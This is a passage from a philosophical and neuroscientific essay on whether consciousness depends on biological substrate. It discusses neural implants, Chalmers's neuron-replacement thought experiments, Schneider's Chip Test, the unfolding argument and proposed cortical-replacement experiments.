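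This alternative explains the evidence from comb jellies at least as well as Block's hypothesis does. We mostly use behaviour to judge which animals are likely to be conscious. If chemical synapses allow better learning, and better learning allows more complex behaviour, then the animals we judge likely to be conscious will have chemical synapses whether or not chemistry matters to experience in any other way.

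Chandaria and colleagues call a constraint indirect if a mechanism matters only for the function it makes possible, and direct if the mechanism matters even when something else could perform that function. Only a direct constraint is substrate dependence in the strict sense. Schwitzgebel draws a similar distinction in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and thinks Block explores both sides of it.

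The direct version is hard to state precisely. The blog post objects that whatever realizes one causal role also has a causal role at a lower level, so the dispute may be about how fine a level of function matters. A defender of Block could accept that and say the relevant level is the movement of ions and transmitters, but then a device that reproduced those movements should be conscious even if it was not alive.

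### Dendrites and glia

Dendrites are the branches through which a neuron receives most of its input. In 2020, Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed that consciousness depends on how the dendrites of certain large cells in the cortex, called pyramidal neurons, combine two kinds of signal. Dendrites near the cell body receive mainly sensory input, while a long dendrite reaching towards the brain's surface receives mainly feedback from other areas. If both signals arrive together, the long dendrite can produce a calcium spike, and the cell fires a burst. In mice, general anaesthesia largely disconnected the long dendrite from the cell body, as expected if combining the signals matters for consciousness.

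An electrode can make a pyramidal neuron fire by exciting its axon, without any input to the cell's dendrites. This doesn't show that phosphenes can occur without dendritic integration, because the resulting spikes travel to other areas, which can send feedback to the long dendrites of cells in V1 and elsewhere. A phosphene may depend on that feedback. A better test would block dendritic calcium spikes while stimulating V1. If phosphenes depend on these calcium spikes, the person should see nothing, even if the stimulated cells fire as strongly as before.

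A positive result would not show whether a non-living device could combine signals in the same way. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, accept that experiments have linked dendritic integration to consciousness but point out that nobody has shown that its relevant features are unique to biology. Advocates of a role for dendrites can accept this point. In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Borjan Milinkovic defends "biological computationalism", which treats dendrites and electric fields as part of how the brain computes.

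Glia include astrocytes, star-shaped cells that clear transmitters from around synapses and respond to neural activity with slow calcium signals. Some researchers have suggested that conscious processing in the brain requires astrocytes. Electrodes disturb only the glia immediately around them, so the fact that people with implants continue to have percepts is only weak evidence against this idea. But evidence that the human brain needs astrocytes for conscious processing would not show that every conscious system needs them. Klatzmann and Doerig compare this to arithmetic, which depends on biological features when people do it but not when calculators do.

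### Do strong currents count against field theories?

Active neurons produce electric and magnetic fields. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden thinks consciousness is information in the brain's overall electromagnetic field. When many neurons fire at the same time, their fields combine into a larger pattern, which can slightly alter the voltage across neurons' membranes and so influence when they fire. Chandaria and colleagues explain that, on this theory, an ordinary computer would be the wrong kind of system for consciousness because engineers design chips to suppress such interactions.

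Cortical implants seem to offer a test, since their currents produce strong fields. If a current I spreads evenly in all directions, the field at distance r is roughly

E = I / (4πσr²),

where σ is the tissue's conductivity, about 0.3 siemens per metre. Fernández and colleagues' volunteer needed an average of 66.8 microamperes to see a phosphene. Half a millimetre from the electrode, that gives

E = 66.8 × 10⁻⁶ / (4π × 0.3 × 0.0005²) ≈ 71 volts per metre.

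The brain's own fields are typically no more than a few volts per metre. The volunteer remained conscious and saw a small light, so her experience did not require the field near the electrode to stay close to its natural strength. This is evidence against a simple theory that any strong disturbance of the field seriously disrupts experience.

This evidence counts for much less against McFadden's theory. The artificial field weakens quickly with distance and would be about 0.7 volts per metre at 5 millimetres, so most of the brain's field would hardly change. The artificial field is also brief. In Hughes and colleagues' touch experiments, each pulse delivered current for 600 microseconds, so at 100 pulses per second the current was on only 6% of the time. A field theorist can say that the neurons' own field carried the experience between pulses, or that the phosphene itself was a change in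 the field.

The more basic difficulty is that a pulse changes both the field and the firing. To separate their effects, researchers would have to change the field without changing which neurons fire or when, and find out whether the experience changed. That may be impossible if, as McFadden thinks, the field influences firing.

### Weighing three hypotheses

Bayes' rule shows how implants can be strong evidence against one view and no evidence about another. Consider three hypotheses about the pathway from a sense organ to an experience:

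- Every stage must be biological.
- Only the central stage, which realizes the experience, must be biological.
- No stage has to be biological.

Suppose we give the three hypotheses prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The evidence is that people report percepts when a device has taken over an early stage. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of this evidence if the hypothesis is true. It might be 0.01 for the first hypothesis, under which such reports would be very surprising, and 0.95 for each of the other two, under which we would expect them. These figures are illustrative, and 0.2 is high for the first hypothesis, since few researchers hold it.

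To update, we multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total, 0.762:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every stage must be biological | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.26% |
| Only the central stage must be | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 49.87% |
| No stage must be | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 49.87% |

The probability of the first hypothesis falls below 0.3%, and the other two remain equally probable. More successful cochlear implants, however many, would not favor either of those two, because each success is equally likely under both.

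Klatzmann and Doerig think phosphenes from a cortical implant are already a problem for anyone who holds that biology matters in itself, because that person would always have to doubt the user's reports. But the implant leaves the neurons of the visual cortex in place, so someone who thinks only the central stage of visual processing must be biological can accept the reports.

The likelihoods would differ if a device replaced part of the central stage. Imagine that a chip took over a piece of cortex that everyone agreed helped to realize sight, and the patient passed every visual test and reported seeing normally. If no stage has to be biological, this result might again have a likelihood of 0.95 for a well-made chip. The likelihood under the second hypothesis depends on why the central stage must be biological:

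- **Only living tissue can do the job.** The chip should fail, so success might have a likelihood of 0.05. Starting from even odds, this version would fall to 5%.
- **A chip can do the job, but without experience.** The patient would behave and report just as before, so the likelihood would be 0.95. The odds would stay even.

If we divided the second hypothesis equally between these versions, each would start at about 25%. A successful central replacement would lower the probability that only biology can perform the function to about 2%. It would raise the probability of the strict form of substrate dependence to 33%, and that of the view that no stage must be biological from 50% to 66%. The strict form would therefore remain half as probable as its rival.

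A failed replacement would be much weaker evidence, because the first such chips would probably fail for engineering reasons even if experience did not depend on living tissue.

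## Would replacing neurons one by one preserve experience?

No surgeon has replaced a part of the brain that helps realize an experience, so philosophers have tried to work out what would happen through thought experiments. Their best-known argument concludes that experience would survive even if silicon chips replaced every neuron. It assumes that each chip functions exactly like the neuron it replaces, which no existing implant does.

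### Where the thought experiment came from

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described an early version of this thought experiment in 1980, in a commentary on Searle's paper *Minds, brains, and programs*. Searle had argued that running a program could not by itself give a machine understanding, because understanding depends on the particular causal powers of brains. Pylyshyn imagined computer chips replacing more and more of a person's brain cells, each programmed to respond to its inputs just as the original cell did. He wrote that, on Searle's view, the person would keep talking as before but "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn thought this was absurd. His example concerned the meaning of the person's words rather than what the person experienced.

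In 1985, the philosopher Tom Cuda discussed neural replacement in *Against neural chauvinism*, whose title refers to the view that only creatures with neurons can have minds. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used replacement to defend what he calls the principle of organizational invariance. It holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization, and in corresponding states, have exactly the same experience.

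A functional organization consists of parts, the possible states of each part, and rules for how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers expects a neuron-by-neuron description to be sufficient. He accepts that a silicon duplicate without experience is logically possible, but argues that it could not exist under the actual laws of nature.

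The argument still has influence. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists gradual replacement among the reasons for thinking that computers could have experiences.

### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. Chalmers starts by supposing that a silicon duplicate of his brain would have no qualia at all. He then argues:

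1. A series of small steps could turn his brain into the duplicate. Each step replaces a neuron or two with chips that do exactly the same job, so the functional organization never changes.
2. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
3. Sudden loss is implausible. Replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, would switch off a rich experience.
4. If experience fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid.
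5. That is implausible too, because this person is rational and attentive, and such people can generally judge their own experiences correctly.
6. The silicon duplicate is therefore probably conscious after all.

Chalmers imagines a person partway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, at a basketball game. Joe admires the bright red uniforms but sees only a tepid pink, and he complains about the noise although he hears only a distant rumble. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their behaviour and judgement change too, while Joe's stay the same.

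*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents a different version of the argument, in which replacing one neuron makes no difference to experience, so replacing them all makes none. This resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never destroys a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Chalmers denies that his argument has this form. He allows that each step might dim experience a little, and objects only to the situation Joe would then be in.

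Chalmers's argument assumes from the first step that each chip exactly duplicates the function of the neuron it replaces. He imagines a chip with tiny sensors for electrical signals and chemicals, a processor that works out the neuron's response, and other parts that produce the right electrical and chemical outputs. If the duplication were not exact, Joe's behaviour might change as his experience faded, and he might correctly notice both changes.

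### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open whether a silicon duplicate might see blue where the original person sees red. People in the middle of the series could see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility:

1. Suppose the duplicate sees blue where the original person sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten steps, each covering a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must change the colour by an amount that a person could notice.
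3. Build the silicon circuit for that step and install it next to the neurons it duplicates, with a switch that puts one or the other in control.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the colour "dance" between two noticeably different shades.
5. The two circuits do the same job, so the person's judgements don't change. The person notices nothing, even while staring at the colour.
6. This is extremely implausible, so the duplicate probably sees red.

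The argument can't rule out a very slight difference in shade, because ten steps, each causing a change too small to notice, could add up to a noticeable one. Larger steps would reduce the possible difference, but replacing half the brain at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the new one. Chalmers suggests that if colour experience depends mainly on one small area of visual cortex, a single switch could replace that whole area.

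In 1995 he thought this was the more powerful of his two arguments. He has since come to prefer the fading argument, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025).

### Does the argument beg the question?

Block objected in 2019 that the argument assumes its conclusion. As Seth summarizes it, if consciousness depends on the substrate, replacing the neurons would change the person's experience even if their behaviour stayed the same.

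Chalmers can answer that he infers, rather than assumes, that experience stays the same. His premise is that rational, attentive people are generally right about their experiences. But the evidence for that premise comes entirely from people whose brains are made of neurons. To apply it to Joe, we have to assume that replacing half of his neurons does not affect how reliable his judgements about his experiences are, and someone who believes in substrate dependence has no reason to grant that.

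Mogensen describes a related point that Block made in 2023. Chalmers says nothing is wrong with Joe, because his brain works just as the original one did. Yet Joe is mistaken whenever he describes his experience, so it seems natural to say that his introspection is malfunctioning. We can deny this by appealing to his intact functional organization only if we already think that organization is all that matters. Mogensen agrees with Block, but would not be surprised if someone found a way to repair Chalmers's argument, since Joe's situation is clearly bizarre.

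Searle thought that someone in Joe's position might know what was happening. He imagined a patient who is going blind and wants to say so, but hears their own voice announce that they see a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in this patient's brain could form the new belief that they are going blind, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. This is a good reply unless a belief can change without any change in how the brain functions.

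### Could a chip do exactly what a neuron does?

Other critics reject an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that a chip could exactly duplicate a neuron. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material doesn't make sense. Two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree. A chip might respond a millisecond late, for example, or slightly alter how closely two processes coincide. As chips replace more neurons, such differences build up, and the person's behaviour changes at least in small ways. Experience could then change along with behaviour, "first a little, then a lot".

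According to Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy and do not respond in exactly the same way every time, so a chip only has to respond in a way that the neuron might have.

Noise does not excuse every difference, however. Suppose the time a neuron takes to pass on a signal varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, and a chip always takes half a millisecond longer than the neuron's average. (These numbers are invented.) Each response of the chip is well within the neuron's normal range. But in a chain of 100 neurons, independent random variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only

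√100 × 1 = 10 milliseconds,

whereas 100 chips would add 100 × 0.5 = 50 milliseconds. The whole chain would be five standard deviations slower than normal.

An engineer could fix this by correcting the average delay and adding random variation. Godfrey-Smith also points out that neurons change as a result of their own activity, which would be harder to deal with. A lasting duplicate would have to copy how the neuron changes over a lifetime as well as how it responds today.

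The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the more specific example of nitric oxide. Most of the signals discussed so far pass between neurons at synapses, and a chip could in principle have one sensor for each synapse. But neurons also signal with nitric oxide, a small molecule that passes freely through cell membranes and can reach nearby cells whether or not they share a synapse. As Seth explains Cao's argument, a silicon replacement would need to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of it, at more places than is feasible.

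Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues more generally that evolution has entangled the brain's signalling with its metabolism. For instance, neurons and glia also use ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, as a signal. Simulating the chemistry in full would take an enormous amount of computing, since even a fraction of a millisecond of interaction between two proteins takes a great deal. Cao is more optimistic about devices that duplicate one narrow ability under controlled conditions, because fewer of the tissue's properties matter. The artificial circuit that timed a rat's blink is such a device.

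### Spikes that protect the cell

Even a neuron's spikes may depend partly on its metabolism. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that neurons sometimes fire to use up surplus energy. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, make ATP from a related molecule called ADP. The cell turns ATP back into ADP when it uses the energy.
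2. When a neuron receives little input, it uses less ATP, so ADP becomes scarce and production almost stops.
3. Electrons that would have helped to make ATP escape and form reactive oxygen species, which are toxic in large amounts.
4. A spike uses ATP, which supplies new ADP, restarts production and reduces the leak.

Very heavy use of energy also produces reactive oxygen species, so a neuron would sometimes need to fire less to protect itself. In one of their models, Chintaluri and Vogels combine both cases in a single signal:

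metabolic signal = R × (A − A₀),

where R is the level of reactive oxygen species, A is the level of ATP, and A₀ is the level of ATP at which R is lowest. If both R and A are high, the signal is strongly positive and the model neuron fires without any input. If R is high but A is low, the signal is strongly negative and the model neuron stays silent even when its inputs would normally make it fire.

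This remains a hypothesis. Other cells produce more reactive oxygen species when they use little energy, but nobody had observed this in neurons when the paper appeared. If the hypothesis is right, a chip that responded only to synaptic inputs would fail to produce some of the neuron's spikes, and the cells that normally receive them would behave differently.

But a chip would not need to be alive to produce those spikes. Chintaluri and Vogels produced them in computer models by tracking a few quantities, and a chip could do the same without having any mitochondria to protect. The proposal therefore adds to the list of things a duplicate must copy, but doesn't show that the duplicate must be a living cell.

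### What follows if no duplicate is possible

Chalmers anticipates the objection that silicon might be unable to do a neuron's job. He answers that his principle concerns only systems that share the brain's organization, so if no silicon system could share it, the principle would not apply to silicon but would still be true. Cao accepts this and disputes only whether anything physically very different from a brain could have the same organization.

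A functionalist can therefore agree with her whole argument, since it does not defend substrate dependence in the strict sense. Seth is more critical of the thought experiment. He thinks we can learn little about the actual world by imagining something we have good reason to believe could not happen in it.

How much this matters depends on how small the unavoidable differences are. If a chip altered a person's behaviour only slightly, a functionalist would expect their experience to change only slightly. Godfrey-Smith's objection is stronger if small differences add up to large ones. Nobody knows whether they would. He also says that the failure of the replacement argument does not by itself show that biological details matter to experience.

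### Vague boundaries and whole-brain patterns

Mogensen grants that exact duplicates are possible but still rejects the argument. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle gradually replaced the bronze with gold, at some stage it would be unclear whether the statue still counted as bronze. But it would never become a faint bronze of Aristotle or a bronze of someone else, because its shape would stay the same.

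In the same way, suppose an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain, and only brain activity can be an experience. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still brain activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none, but he does not have a faded one.

Some theories of vagueness make this more exact by considering every acceptable way of drawing the line. Suppose that acceptable definitions of a brain require anywhere from 30% to 70% of its working cells to be living neurons, with the cut-offs spread evenly over that range. (These figures are also invented.) If 60% of Joe's cells are living neurons, he has a brain according to

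(60 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30) = 75% of the definitions.

He has the full experience on those definitions and none on the other 25%. None of the definitions implies that he has a faint experience that he mistakes for a vivid one, and no single replacement takes him from definitely conscious to definitely unconscious.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that there could be no fact about whether someone is having an experience. Mogensen replies that life evolved gradually from single cells to humans, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals would be surprising. He adds that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies experience with brain activity should expect borderline cases of experience.

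He also considers the view that there is a sharp line we cannot locate, so that replacing a single neuron would end a vivid experience. To make this less strange, he imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again in ever fainter pencil. The writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until the sentence becomes illegible. The physical basis of an experience might likewise degrade without the experience seeming any dimmer.

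The case is harder if surgeons replace all of Joe's visual neurons first. If experience requires living tissue, it seems that Joe should lose his sight and keep his other senses, while insisting that he can see. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by assuming that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of a larger pattern. Joe's visual chips contribute to that pattern, so he has either the whole experience, including vision, or none. Blindness from damage to the visual cortex is different because the larger pattern then contains no visual information.

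Under local recurrence theory, that assumption is false because activity within the visual areas can be conscious by itself. But Mogensen points out that a person might not be able to report such local activity. Someone who accepts the theory should then also doubt a premise of Chalmers's argument, that people can always judge their own experiences correctly.

If a chip replaced a small part of someone's visual cortex, Mogensen's position implies that the person should still see normally, because nearly all of the larger pattern would still be activity in living neurons and so would clearly count as brain activity. A successful implant of this kind would therefore not be evidence against Mogensen's position.

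### Same function, different causal structure

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, experience is the way a system's physical parts affect one another, so what a system does doesn't determine what it experiences. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far the causal structure of the whole system goes beyond that of its separate parts.

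Two devices can perform the same function but have different causal structures. In the first, units A and B each copy the other's last value. If A starts at 1 and B at 0, A's successive values are 1, 0, 1, 0. In the second, four units hold the values 1, 0, 1 and 0 and pass them down a line to the output, which produces the same sequence. Φ is above zero for the first device because A and B affect each other, but zero for the second because it has no feedback.

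These two devices are not duplicates in Chalmers's sense, because their parts depend on one another in different ways. The theory could therefore be compatible with his view of chips that physically affect one another just as neurons do. The two views conflict when Chalmers extends the series to a single operator who does every neuron's job in turn and keeps written records of the neurons' states. He thinks the experience would survive even then. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have argued that a conventional computer simulating a brain would not have the brain's experience, because its physical parts do not affect one another as neurons do.

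Supporters of the theory must therefore accept that experience could disappear while the system's reports stayed the same. In the unfolding argument, critics object that every network with loops has a loop-free counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, so no behavioural test could confirm the difference in experience that the theory predicts. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalist theories face a similar problem. Different programs can also produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so behaviour can't show which program's internal workings matter.

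### Do real implants provide the first step?

Chalmers answered the objection that neuron replacement is science fiction by pointing to prosthetic arms and legs and predicting that prosthetic eyes were coming. He saw no reason in principle why prosthetic neurons could not follow. Retinal implants have since partly fulfilled his prediction about eyes. But his series of replacements begins when an exact duplicate replaces a neuron that helps to realize an experience, so a better prosthetic eye is not an early stage in it. No implant has made such a replacement. The electronic neurons that have worked in living circuits were in a lobster's stomach ganglion.

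Implants show that some of the brain's inputs can be artificial and very coarse. But because these devices are not functional duplicates of what they replace, they don't test what happens to experience when function stays the same. Cochlear implant users who hear muffled or high-pitched voices can say so. Their experience and judgement change together, like those of the person falling asleep and unlike Joe's.

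Replacing a single neuron would not tell us much either. People lose neurons without noticing, so a patient would probably report no change even if the chip did nothing. An informative first step would have to replace enough tissue that its loss alone would leave an obvious gap. Consider a blind spot one degree wide, two degrees from the centre of gaze. By the magnification formula for V1, it corresponds to a patch of cortex about 6.1 millimetres across, with an area of

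π × (6.1 ÷ 2)² ≈ 29 square millimetres.

The device would have to perform the functions of about 1.5 million neurons, assuming roughly 50,000 neurons per square millimetre of cortical surface. Surgeons would also need to show that the patient was blind in that part of the visual field when the device was off.

No such case exists, but devices have already stood in for hair cells and photoreceptors, which is some reason to think that engineers could also replace parts of the cortex. This gives weaker support than the thought experiment does to the claim that experience would survive the replacement, because it assumes that the material matters no more in the cortex than in the ear. A piano's keys can be ivory, plastic or wood without changing the notes, but we can't infer that its strings could be wood as well, because the strings do a different job.

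Chalmers's argument does not need that assumption. He imagines replacing neurons in the brain while keeping their function fixed, and asks whether a rational person could be so badly wrong about their own experience. We can doubt his answer, or doubt that exact duplicates are possible, but his argument is at least about the brain tissue in dispute.

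## Could reports from implanted people settle the question?

If a device replaced part of someone's cortex and the person reported normal experience, that would show that the device could perform the functions of the living neurons it replaced, including any that lead the person to say "I can see". The report would not convince someone who thinks experience could vanish while those functions continued, because the implanted person would give the same report either way.

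### The Chip Test

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) imagines a patient in 2045 who stays awake while surgeons use a microchip to replace a part of the brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness. The patient checks whether anything has gone missing, such as part of the visual field. If it has, Schneider writes, "you will probably notice."

She proposed this Chip Test to find out whether machines made of such chips could be conscious. Unlike Chalmers, she doesn't assume that the chips duplicate the original tissue exactly. If the patient notices no loss, she concludes this kind of chip can support consciousness in the right surroundings, but a machine made of the same chips could still lack consciousness because its parts were organized differently. A single failure would show little, since the chip might be faulty. But in *Artificial You*, Schneider says ten years of failure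 with every available kind of chip would be strong evidence that machines made from them are not conscious.

### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, object that the Chip Test can't convince the people it is for. They call this the audience problem. Suppose surgeons replace a whole brain in 100 steps, and the patient reports no loss after any of them. The test is for people who doubt that the patient is conscious after step 100, whatever the patient says. But these people also need a reason to believe the patient's reports after step 99, or step 50. A gradual change may be easier to miss than a sudden one. People who would have believed the patient after step 100 anyway don't need the test.

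Schneider could reply that the early reports are trustworthy because nearly all of the brain is still alive. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer with a simplified example. Suppose one region of the brain normally hosts the feeling of thirst, and a separate introspection system sends it a signal and reads the reply. Magnetic pulses silence the thirst region, and a chip takes over its inputs and outputs. If the chip reproduces those outputs well, the introspection system receives the usual reply, and the patient concludes that they feel thirsty. Even if the introspection system is healthy living tissue, it could receive that reply whether or not anything felt thirst.

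Real introspection is probably more complicated, but the objection requires only that it depend on signals from the replaced region. An engineer who was honestly trying to copy the region's outputs could produce the same false belief, so the objection doesn't depend on the "sham" chips Schneider discusses, which deliberately mislead their users. She thinks such chips would be expensive to develop and hard to keep secret.

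The Chip Test could still detect a chip that works badly, because the patient might notice and report a difference. Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest using the test to check whether a chip preserves the kind of organization that is important according to a particular theory.

### Two types of biological naturalism

Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, which is strict substrate dependence, a machine could in principle process information just as a brain does, but only the living system would be conscious.

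According to Type B, living systems can process information in ways that other systems can't, and consciousness depends on that processing. Type B is therefore compatible with functionalism.

Klatzmann and Doerig accept that Type A could be true, but argue that nobody could ever gather evidence for it, because a patient with a perfect chip would give the same reports and get the same test results whether or not any experience remained.

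Type B is testable if its supporters name a feature, show that only living systems can have it, and show that consciousness changes when the feature does. One candidate is the continuous variation of voltages in the brain. Digital computers store numbers with limited precision, and in a chaotic system tiny errors soon grow large, so a computer could not follow a chaotic brain's exact course for long. This might not matter, since computers can't follow the weather's exact course either but can still capture important features of hurricanes. To test whether chaos matters, supporters of Type B would have to predict, for example, which patterns of chaotic activity go with consciousness and which do not. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial.

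### The unfolding argument

Klatzmann and Doerig's case against Type A resembles the one *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) makes against theories that tie consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. Two such theories, integrated information theory and local recurrence theory, require loops, in which activity returns to where it started.

To unfold a network is to replace its loops with extra units. Suppose one unit counts clicks by adding each new click to its own last total. Over three moments, three units in a row can do the same without a loop, with each adding any new click to the total it receives from the unit before. If clicks arrive at the first and third moments, both versions give the totals 1, 1 and 2. The argument then runs:

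1. Scientific tests of consciousness ultimately rely on people's reports, or on measurements that reliably go with those reports.
2. For any network with loops, a loop-free network could produce the same outputs from the same inputs.
3. Experiments that measure only inputs and outputs can't tell the two networks apart.
4. We can't use brain activity to decide which network is conscious, because we are trying to find out what kind of activity matters.
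5. Therefore, if a theory says that only the network with loops is conscious, no experiment can test it. If it accepts that the loop-free network could be conscious too, then loops are not necessary and the theory is false.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a loop-free implant that replaces the brain's sound-processing areas. It would receive and send the same spikes as the original tissue, so the person would still say they heard the rain and understood speech. The argument about Type A has the same form, but it concerns living tissue instead of loops.

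Some critics reply that we know about experience from our own case, not just from reports. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that science needs measurements, and that we can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. Researchers who tried the implant themselves would face the same problem, because if it worked perfectly, they would believe they could still hear whether or not that was true.

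Another reply is that we trust other people's reports partly because their brains resemble ours. A chip weakens that resemblance, so the same words might be weaker evidence of experience. This is a fair reason for caution, but it leaves open which differences between a chip and a neuron matter.

The argument may also rule out too much. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) points out that systems with identical reports can differ internally in many ways, which creates a problem for most current theories, not only those that require loops. It traces the problem to inferring experience from reports. Type B faces it too, because systems that process information differently can also give the same reports. Researchers can still test Type B in ordinary human brains by disturbing a feature and asking what changes, but extending the results to every possible system is harder.

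### Must a Type A supporter doubt a phosphene?

Klatzmann and Doerig think the case of Fernández and colleagues' blind volunteer, who reported seeing lights (phosphenes), is already close to their imaginary one. They argue that a supporter of Type A would always have to suspect that she reported the lights without experiencing them.

This doesn't follow, because her implant only stimulated living cortex. A supporter of Type A could doubt her report if they thought that even the first trigger of an experience had to be biological, or that artificially evoked firing was the wrong kind. But Type A requires neither belief. The argument that Type A is untestable therefore depends on the imaginary chip, which takes over the processing, and not on any existing patient.

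### Losing sight without noticing

Schneider's prediction that patients would notice a loss is also doubtful. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. It is about 5 degrees wide, more than twice the width of a thumb at arm's length, yet people rarely notice it even with the other eye closed. A chip could leave a gap of that size without the patient mentioning it.

Some people fail to notice that they are completely blind. In Anton's syndrome, damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain causes blindness that the patient denies. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who, after strokes, walked into objects but denied that she had lost her sight and gave invented accounts of her surroundings.

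Blindness alone does not seem to cause the denial. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who could perceive only light after his first strokes but did not deny his blindness. He developed Anton's syndrome five years later, after another stroke. That paper links the denial to damage in visual areas beyond V1. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* says the cause of the denial is unknown but probably more often involves damaged connections in the parietal lobe.

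These patients show that noticing a loss depends on brain systems that a stroke, or a badly designed chip, could disrupt. Their behaviour reveals the loss, for example when they walk into furniture, so they are not examples of Chalmers's fading qualia, in which Joe keeps all his abilities.

People's reports can also understate their abilities. In blindsight, some people with damage to V1 say they see nothing in part of the visual field but can guess the location or movement of objects there far better than chance. A test of ability could show that the reports of people with Anton's syndrome are mistaken, but passing one would not show that a person had a visual experience. A good experiment would need both reports and tests of ability.

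### A more decisive experiment

Researchers could begin with a patch of V1 that serves one degree of the visual field. No current device could replace even that much cortex, but the experiment might go as follows:

1. Silence the patch reversibly and confirm that the participant goes blind in the matching part of the visual field.
2. Connect a device that takes over the patch's inputs from the thalamus and neighbouring cortex, sends outputs to the same places the patch did, and responds to feedback from later visual areas. A device that only sent signals forward would be more like an ordinary implant placed one stage later.
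3. Switch at random between the living patch, the working device, no device, and a device that replays old signals. Neither the participant nor the tester should know which is active.
4. Show striped patterns entirely within the affected area. The participant says which way the stripes run and how clearly they saw them.

The stripes must not be predictable from their surroundings, because the brain tends to fill in a gap with whatever lies around it. The replayed signals would show whether the participant's answers depended on the device's processing of the current image.

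The researchers could also ask the participant to say whether the active circuit had just changed from the living patch to the working device, with a change on half the trials. This would be a real version of the switch in Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. Suppose the participant could tell on one trial in ten and guessed on the others. The expected score would be

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.50) = 55%.

A participant who was guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 50 ÷ √n percentage points after n trials. After 100 trials the standard error is 5 points, so a score of 55% could easily be luck. After 900 trials it is about 1.7 points, and 55% would be three standard errors above chance. Failing to notice a difference in a short session would therefore be weak evidence that the two circuits produced the same experience.

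The main possible results would mean different things:

| Result with the working device | What it would suggest | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant can't identify the stripes and reports a gap | The device doesn't do the patch's job | Whether the engineering or the material is to blame |
| The participant identifies the stripes but reports seeing nothing | The device supports visual guesses but not the processing that leads to reports of seeing | Which missing feature matters, and whether another device could supply it |
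| The participant reports normal sight but can't identify the stripes | The reports are unreliable, as in Anton's syndrome | Whether the participant has some inaccurate visual experience |
| The participant passes every test and can't detect the switch | A non-living device can do the patch's job, including its part in producing reports | Whether Type A is true, and whether V1 helps to realize sight at all |

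The second result would be especially useful for testing Type B. If restoring feedback to the device made the stripes visible again, that would be evidence that feedback matters for conscious sight, but it would not show that the feedback had to come from living cells.

Even after the last result, a supporter of a higher-order theory could say that the device had merely replaced a cause of sight.

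### Joining an artificial hemisphere to a living one

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed replacing much more of the brain, which would reduce this last problem. An artificial hemisphere would replace one half of the brain and exchange signals with the living half through the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two. If the person saw both halves of the visual field as a single scene, Watanabe would conclude that the artificial hemisphere was conscious and shared its experience with the living one.

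A whole hemisphere includes the visual areas, the prefrontal cortex and most other places where theorists locate consciousness, so fewer theorists could dismiss an artificial one as only a source of input. The person judging the result would also have an entire living hemisphere, and people can remain conscious after surgeons remove or disconnect the other.

But the audience problem remains. Suppose the living hemisphere is the left one, which controls speech in most people. In an ordinary brain, the left hemisphere can report what appears on the left side of the visual field because the right hemisphere sends it signals about that side. An artificial hemisphere that sent the same signals would produce the same report, even if it had no experience. The living hemisphere might use the signals to create the experience of the left side itself, with the artificial hemisphere acting as an elaborate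 sensory implant.

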